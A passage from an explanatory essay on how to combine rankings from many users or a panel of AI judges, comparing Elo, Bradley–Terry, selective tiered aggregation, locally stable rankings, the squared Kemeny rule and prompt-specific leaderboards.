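The two averages come from the same votes, so the users' tastes can't explain the gap between them. For each user, Elo starts every model at the same rating and then uses only that user's votes, so any agreement with other people's preferences must come from the user's own choices. This makes it hard to believe Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Elo smooths each user's ranking towards the overall one.

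Bradley–Terry fits are unreliable with so few votes. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that when one model wins every comparison with another, the most likely gap between them is infinite. A model's estimated strength is also infinite if it wins every comparison a user judges it in. With 59 votes, a user judges each of the 20 models about six times, and a model that should win 80% of the time has a 26% chance of winning all six. The software then has to use an arbitrary large number. This could change a few models' places, but it shouldn't erase the agreement that Elo finds, so the 0.04 probably reflects the fitting procedure more than the users.

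Luck also lowers the 0.43. Suppose all users had identical preferences and each ranked the models by their share of wins. If the true win rates $p$ have variance $V$ across the models, and the user judges each model $n$ times, the correlation between the observed and true win rates is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V + \overline{p(1-p)}/n}},$$

where the bar means an average over the models. If the true win rates run evenly from 20% to 80%, this is about 0.7 for a user with 59 votes and 0.5 for a user with 25. If they run from 35% to 65%, it is only about 0.4 even with 59 votes. So luck could explain anything from about half of the gap between 0.43 and perfect agreement to all of it, depending on how far apart the models are.

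A better test would split each user's votes into two halves and rank the models from each half. If a user's two rankings are more like each other than like rankings from equally small samples of other people's votes, the user has distinctive tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues don't report such a test, but they did try to predict each user's ratings of the models from the topics and style of the user's questions. For Elo ratings, the error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average user's ratings for everyone, which suggests that some of the differences between users are real. But they tested the predictor on only 18 users and chose its design based on the results for those same users, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

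Most users don't vote often enough for anyone to study their individual preferences. Aiyer and Shao cite an Arena dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, fewer than three each on average. The information about individual preferences is therefore missing before anyone applies an aggregation rule. A developer with a panel of AI agents can avoid this by asking each agent as many questions as necessary, which may also reveal that a single agent has several preference orders.

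### When leaving out detail is the point

Arguably, a summary is supposed to discard detail, and a developer who has to choose one of eight plans can't act on 95 bits of it.

This reply is convincing when the missing detail wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a company has to pick one model for all its users. In both of Haghtalab and colleagues' populations, A has the best average position, at exactly 3, and wins every majority comparison. A company that judges by either standard should pick A whichever population it has. The difference matters when the company can offer three models, or when it especially wants to avoid giving users their least favourite. A is the least favourite of 40% of the split population and 20% of the mixed one.

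The reply also works when the agents are estimating the same thing and disagree only because of independent errors. A better estimate is then more useful to the developer than a list of those errors, but the developer still needs to know how uncertain the estimate is.

Bakshi and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry scores underestimate how often the better of two closely related models wins. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so someone who only wants the order can ignore the problem. But a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should look at the direct votes.

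A single ranking is harder to defend when its readers have different needs, because each might want a different part of the detail it leaves out. Even when one ranking is enough, there is little reason to delete the agents' original rankings. Ten agents' rankings of six items fit into twelve bytes, so a developer can publish the combined ranking and keep the originals for anyone who wants to check it.

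## Outputs that keep more than one order

Few people will read the agents' original rankings, even if a developer publishes them. A developer who wants readers to notice a disagreement has to show it in the result itself. The four main ways to do this keep different things, and each leaves some decisions to the developer:

| Output | What it keeps | What it costs | What the developer still decides |
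|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers, with no order inside a tier | Which comparisons met little dissent | Sometimes nearly all the comparisons | How much dissent to accept |
| A ranking that makes room for blocs | Something that each large bloc likes, near the top | Many comparisons from each user | How large a bloc must be |
| A separate ranking for each task or prompt | Differences between tasks | A very large number of votes | Which prompts to group together |
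| One ranking with margins, blocs and uncertainty | Most of the profile | The reader's time | Which order comes first |

### Leaving contested pairs unranked

In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025) propose not ranking two items against each other when too many people disagree about their order. Their *selective ranking* sorts the items into tiers. Every item in a higher tier ranks above every item in a lower one, but items in the same tier aren't ranked against each other. This makes it a *partial order*, and two items in the same tier needn't be equally good.

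The developer chooses a dissent level $\tau$, which can be anything from zero up to just below one half. With $p$ agents, item $i$ may be in a higher tier than item $j$ only if

$$\#\{\text{agents that do not prefer } i \text{ to } j\} \le \tau p.$$

Indifferent agents count as dissenters here. Among all the ways of forming tiers that meet this condition, the selective ranking is the one that compares the most pairs. The algorithm for finding it is short:

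1. For every two items $i$ and $j$, count the agents that prefer $i$ to $j$ or are indifferent.
2. Draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if the count is above $\tau p$. The arrow means that $j$ can't be in a higher tier than $i$.
3. Put two items in the same tier if the arrows lead from each of them to the other, directly or through other items.
4. Order the tiers so that the remaining arrows point downwards.

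In the five-agent example, three agents rank the plans A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If the developer tolerates 20% dissent, $\tau p$ is 1. Three agents prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so there are arrows in both directions, and the same is true of A and C. All three plans end up in one tier, although all five agents prefer B to C. Tiers can't express a result in which B is above C and A is comparable with neither. If the developer tolerates 40% dissent, $\tau p$ is 2 and the arrows supported by only two agents disappear, leaving the full order A, B, C.

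So a modest change in the setting gives the developer a complete ranking instead of none. At 40%, the two dissenters also lose on both pairs they care about, because the limit applies to each comparison separately and the same minority can lose every time.

The method handles cycles well. Condorcet's three agents produce a single tier at every permitted level, which describes their views fairly. Under Borda's rule, adding a plan can reverse the order of two existing plans, but here it can only merge tiers that were separate. Merging can still hide agreement between the agents. With only B and C on the list, the selective ranking puts B first because every agent prefers it, but adding A puts B and C in the same tier.

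Kadekodi and colleagues tried the method on five collections of votes, ratings and rankings. The table gives the share of pairs that it left unranked when it allowed no dissent, and at the highest useful level below one half:

| Dataset | Voters | Items | Unranked, no dissent | Unranked, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 100 | 7 | 100% | 28.6% |
| *Survivor* | 6 | 39 | 94.9% | 42.5% |
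| Law schools | 5 | 20 | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| Computer science departments | 5 | 175 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

At the highest level, Stanford and Yale share the top tier of law schools. The sushi data give a full order only at 48% dissent, so any complete ranking of the ten kinds overrules nearly half the voters on at least one comparison. The computer science result is disappointing because most of the 175 departments stayed in the same tier, even though the data had no gaps and there were only five voters. This is probably because one long loop of arrows is enough to merge all the departments on it.

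The researchers also removed or reversed 10% of the individual preferences, repeating this 100 times. None of the comparisons in the selective rankings reversed. On the law schools, Kemeny's rule reversed an average of 29.5% of pairs when preferences were missing, while Borda's reversed 1.6%. The selective ranking's result is impressive for the law schools, where it compared nearly every pair, but means little for the computer science departments, where it had a single tier and so no comparisons to reverse.

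They overstate robustness when they write that a comparison made at level $\tau$ would survive if a share $\tau$ of the preferences changed. In the five-agent example at 40%, B overtakes A if only one agent switches from A, B, C to B, A, C.

In a last experiment, they combined five people's labels on 350 chatbot conversations, trained a small detector of toxic content on the combined labels, and compared its predictions with the labels of 118 other people. The detector's average error was 39.9% with selective aggregation and 44.5% with a version of Borda's rule. Its error was 40% or less for about 60% of the 118 people with selective aggregation, compared with about 20% with Borda's rule or a majority vote. The gap might have been different with another five people's labels.

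Selective aggregation works badly on public leaderboards, because most users compare only a few pairs and the method treats every missing preference as possible dissent. This is much less of a problem with a panel of AI agents, which can compare every pair. But the method uses only the pairwise tallies, so it can't distinguish the split population from the mixed one, since every pair has 40% dissent in both. If the method is set to tolerate less dissent than that, it puts all six models in one tier. At 40% or above, it ranks them from A to F.

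### Making room for blocs

Haghtalab and colleagues instead keep a full ranking but change who has influence over the top of it. A shortlist $W$ of $k$ items is *locally stable* if

$$\Pr[\text{a random user prefers } a \text{ to every item in } W] \le \frac{1}{k}$$

for every item $a$ that isn't on it. The idea is that a group with more than a $1/k$ share of the users is large enough to deserve one of the $k$ places. A ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all pass this test.

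In the split population, where 60% rank the models A to F and 40% rank them F to A, the order A to F passes for the top two, because 40% is less than one half. It fails for the top three, because the 40% prefer F to each of A, B and C, and 40% is more than one third. The order A, B, F, C, D, E passes at every length. In the mixed population, the top three, A, B and C, is already stable because it contains everyone's favourite.

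Finding a stable shortlist for a large population is harder, because nobody has the users' full rankings. The method that Haghtalab and colleagues adapt, *iterated rounding*, fills the shortlist in rounds. Leaving out small allowances for sampling error, it works like this:

1. Set aside half of the $k$ places. Find a lottery over shortlists of that size that is stable on average, so that a random user rarely prefers any one item to everything on a randomly drawn shortlist.
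2. Judge each of these shortlists by how many users it satisfies. A user is satisfied if the shortlist's best item, in that user's opinion, is at least as good as the best item of a random draw at least a quarter of the time.
3. Add the shortlist that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. There is always one that leaves at most a quarter.
4. Repeat with the unsatisfied users and half as many places, until the list is full.

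The number of places halves in each round, while the number of unsatisfied users falls at least to a quarter. This is what makes the guarantee work. In a round with $s$ places, at most about $4/s$ of the remaining users are both satisfied and still prefer some particular outside item to everything the round added. Round $t$ has $k/2^t$ places and at most $1/4^{t-1}$ of the users, so the total share that prefers the outside item to the whole list is at most

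$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \frac{1}{4^{t-1}} \cdot \frac{4 \cdot 2^t}{k} = \sum_{t \ge 1} \frac{8}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{t-1}} = \frac{16}{k}.$$

That is 16 times the share that local stability allows. For a shortlist of 16 items or fewer, the limit is 100% or more, so there is no guarantee. To get a ranking, the researchers compute shortlists of 1, 2, 4, 8 items and so on, and list the items in the order they first appear. This multiplies the limit by four, so there is no guarantee for the top 64 places. The case for using the method on an ordinary leaderboard therefore depends on how well it does in tests.

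Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run the method on the votes that Arena (LMArena) had already collected, because it chooses each user's next comparison based on earlier answers, so they simulated users. They took the top 20 models and the 20 largest categories of prompts in a set of 140,000 votes, fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each category, and gave each simulated user a noisy copy of one category's ranking. With little noise, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With moderate noise, it failed only for the top five. With a lot of noise, it passed at every length, because no large blocs remained. The new rankings passed at every length and noise level, as did a simpler version that adds one model at a time and has no guarantee.

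The paper's list of categories suggests why Bradley–Terry failed. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the two largest categories, which together make up 30% of the simulated users, but sixth overall. Since 30% is more than a quarter but less than a third, a proportional ranking would give these users one of the top four places but not necessarily one of the top three, which fits a failure that begins at the top four.

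The harm to these users looks small, though. The second-best models in the two categories were the final Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT-4o, which held the first two places in the overall ranking. Local stability counts the users who miss out on their favourite but doesn't measure how much worse their next choice is, so a failure can be anything from a minor inconvenience to the total exclusion of the 40% in the split population.

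The new methods also need many comparisons from each user. In one run, the version with the guarantee used 39,080 simulated users and asked some of them for as many as 95 comparisons. Comparisons are easy to collect from a panel of agents. If ten agents each rank all six plans, a developer can check all 20 possible shortlists of three directly.

Whether a bloc deserves a place on the shortlist depends on why it disagrees with the rest of the panel. If 40% of the panel prefers plan F because it suits the users they represent, F belongs on the shortlist, but not if they prefer it because they all missed the same bug. When the shortlist has three places, local stability also gives a bloc with two thirds of the users no stronger claim than one with just over one third. Stricter tests give larger blocs more places, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that comparisons of up to $k$ models at a time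 aren't enough to check whether a shortlist passes the best-known of these tests.

### Sharing out the pairs

A different way to represent a minority is to let it decide a proportional share of the comparisons. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, revive a rule that John Kemeny proposed alongside the one that now carries Kemeny's name. It squares each agent's Kendall distance before adding them up:

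$$\text{choose } r \text{ to minimise } \sum_i d(\sigma_i, r)^2.$$

Squaring makes one large distance count more than several small ones, so the result moves towards agents that would otherwise be far from it. In the five-agent example, A, B, C is at distance 0 from three agents and 2 from the other two, so its squared distances add up to 8. B, A, C, which no agent submitted, wins with a total of 5 because it is at distance 1 from every agent.

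When there are only two different rankings, the rule divides the pairs they disagree on in proportion to each ranking's support. The two groups in the split population disagree on all 15 pairs, so the result agrees with the 60% group on nine pairs and with the 40% group on six. Under Kemeny's rule, the result would agree with the 60% group on all 15.

An order can give the minority its share of the pairs without placing anything it likes near the top. Of the 720 possible orders, 90 agree with the majority on nine pairs and with the minority on six, and the rule treats them as equally good. One of them is C, B, A, F, E, D, whose top three still contains nothing that the minority likes. A developer could choose a locally stable order from the 90, such as F, A, C, B, D, E, but the rule doesn't require it.

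Lederer and colleagues also ranked 25 cities by income (40% of the weight), air quality (30%) and sunshine (30%). Under Kemeny's rule, the first seven cities were the seven richest, in order. The squared rule moved Zurich, which is 23rd for sunshine, from third to tenth. Sydney, in the top seven on all three lists, rose from fifth to third.

The guarantees are weaker when there are many different rankings. With six items, the rule can return the exact reverse of a ranking that has about 17% of the weight. The rule is also open to strategic voting. Like Kemeny's rule, it is NP-hard, although the researchers could usually compute it for up to about 80 items.

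Lederer and colleagues recommend the ordinary Kemeny rule for estimating a true order. If six agents on an AI panel rank the plans correctly and four share a mistake, the squared rule will include part of that mistake in its result. The squared rule makes more sense when the four agents want something different.

### A ranking for each prompt

Some disagreement disappears once the question is specific enough. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model to read a prompt and output a leaderboard for it, using a Bradley–Terry model whose scores depend on the prompt. Fitting a separate leaderboard to each kind of task would require many votes. Only 0.6% of the prompts on Chatbot Arena concern SQL, a language for querying databases, so getting the 3,000 to 5,000 votes needed for a stable SQL leaderboard would take around a million votes overall. A model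 trained on all the votes can instead apply what it learned from similar prompts.

Frick and colleagues used up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models. In predicting votes it hadn't seen, the system beat the average leaderboard by several times as much as the average leaderboard beat a coin toss. A company can also give the system its own prompts and get one leaderboard for them without collecting votes. For maths and Chinese, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a leaderboard close to the one based on people's votes. Both categories are large, so this is weaker evidence about rare tasks, where the method would be most useful.

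The researchers then built a *router*, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 it reached first place on Chatbot Arena with a score of 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the best single model available to it. On the usual Elo scale, that 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. When each is scored on its own worst category, the router's lead was 51 points, which means winning about 57% of the time. All four sizes of router they tested beat the best single model, but they acknowledge that the top score, which came from the second smallest, was partly luck.

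The largest router also beat every model it could choose from on LiveBench, a set of questions with checkable answers. So at least some of the changes in ranking from prompt to prompt reflect differences in the models' abilities, and a single overall ranking needlessly hides them.

But the system builds the leaderboard from the prompt alone, so two people who ask whether their novel is ready for publishers get the same one, even if one wants comfort and the other wants the truth. If the whole split population asked that question, its leaderboard would still put F last. A user's past prompts help only as far as they show what kind of task the user has, so the majority's taste still determines the ranking for each prompt.

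### Publishing the disagreement with the ranking

The least drastic option is to publish the consensus ranking together with what it leaves out. For the five agents, this could be: "The consensus ranking is A, B, C. Three of five agents prefer A to B and to C, and all five prefer B to C. The other two rank B, C, A." A reader can work out all five rankings from that.

With larger panels, the developer has to summarise. A summary that gives only the margins would be the same for the split population and the mixed one. Adding a statement such as "40% hold exactly the opposite order" or "no more than 10% share any one order" distinguishes them.

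Confidence intervals measure the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of votes, not the disagreement among voters. Arena already calculates them and shows models as tied when their intervals overlap. The intervals shrink as votes come in, even if voters remain divided. With a million votes from the split population, A would be clearly ahead of F, but 40% of users would still want F. More votes also don't reduce errors that the judges share.

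Several statistical methods for AI judges produce parts of such a report. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability and gives confidence intervals, and its tests include panels of 18 and 20 language models. *BayesJudge* (2026) separates the ambiguity of an item from the unreliability of the judge, so a developer could label a comparison "the judges are careless" or "the question has no clear answer". Yu and colleagues' method separates consensus from disagreement and identifies judges with different standards, but a judge's published sensitivity needs a note that it doesn't measure the judge's quality.

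Saying which part of the ranking is uncertain also helps. Ayyagari found that judges largely agreed on which models were strong and which were weak. They disagreed mostly about the middle of the leaderboard, where rerunning the same judge could also change the order. In three of the 15 head-to-head results that Ayyagari re-examined, the winner depended on the judge. This uncertainty matters to a reader choosing between the fifth and sixth models, but not between the first and last.

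If a developer tries enough ways of grouping ten agents, some grouping will look meaningful by chance, so the developer should check that the same blocs appear on new items before publishing them. Many readers will look only at the first line of the report, so whoever chooses the order shown there still has most of the influence.

### When somebody has to choose

A fair objection to keeping more than one order is that it only postpones the decision, since a system can run one plan at a time and a user usually reads one answer. Kadekodi and colleagues accept that tiers are unsuitable for an election, which must produce a winner.

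However, most decisions need much less than a full order. A full order is useful when the first choice may fall through. Lederer and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee that doesn't know which applicants will accept. A full order is also useful to a system that tries plans until one works.

If the choice is final, only the winner matters. A Condorcet winner is always alone in the top tier at some permitted level of dissent, and the lowest such level measures how contested the choice is. In the five-agent example, Plan A is alone in the top tier, but only at 40% dissent. When no item is alone in the top tier, Kadekodi and colleagues suggest more discussion.

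The order within a shortlist doesn't matter, so a funder with money for three projects could raise the dissent level until the top tier contains exactly three. If no level gives three, the funder may do better to support two or look for more money than to choose three by tie-break. This method works when the agents are judging one quality, but local stability is the better test when they represent users with different needs.

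Some uses don't need a choice for every pair. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) describes training data for a system that orders products in an online shop. Judges from three model families compared 23,000 pairs of products that were next to each other in an existing ranking. The developers kept a pair if at least one judge picked a product and no judge picked the other, which left 10,511 pairs. Of the rest, 12,350 were ties according to all three judges, and only 139 were open conflicts. Dropping more than half of the pairs did no obvious harm, because a model can learn from the others. (The rule is more lenient than selective aggregation, since one judge's choice and two ties are enough to keep a pair.)

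When a choice must be made, leaving two plans unranked passes the decision to whoever or whatever uses the ranking next. A person who understands the disagreement may make a better decision, but a program that picks the first item in an alphabetically listed tier chooses by name alone. Doing nothing favours whichever plan or model is already in use.

Sometimes the most useful output is a warning. If two agents slightly prefer plan A and a third has noticed that the plan would delete the user's files, the system should stop and ask. It will do so if the level of dissent that triggers a stop is set low. But nine independent agents that are each right 68% of the time on yes-or-no questions are unanimous in only about 3% of cases, so a system that stopped at every dissent would rarely act. A developer can keep the low level for actions that nobody can undo, and accept a majority when a mistake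 wastes only a few minutes.
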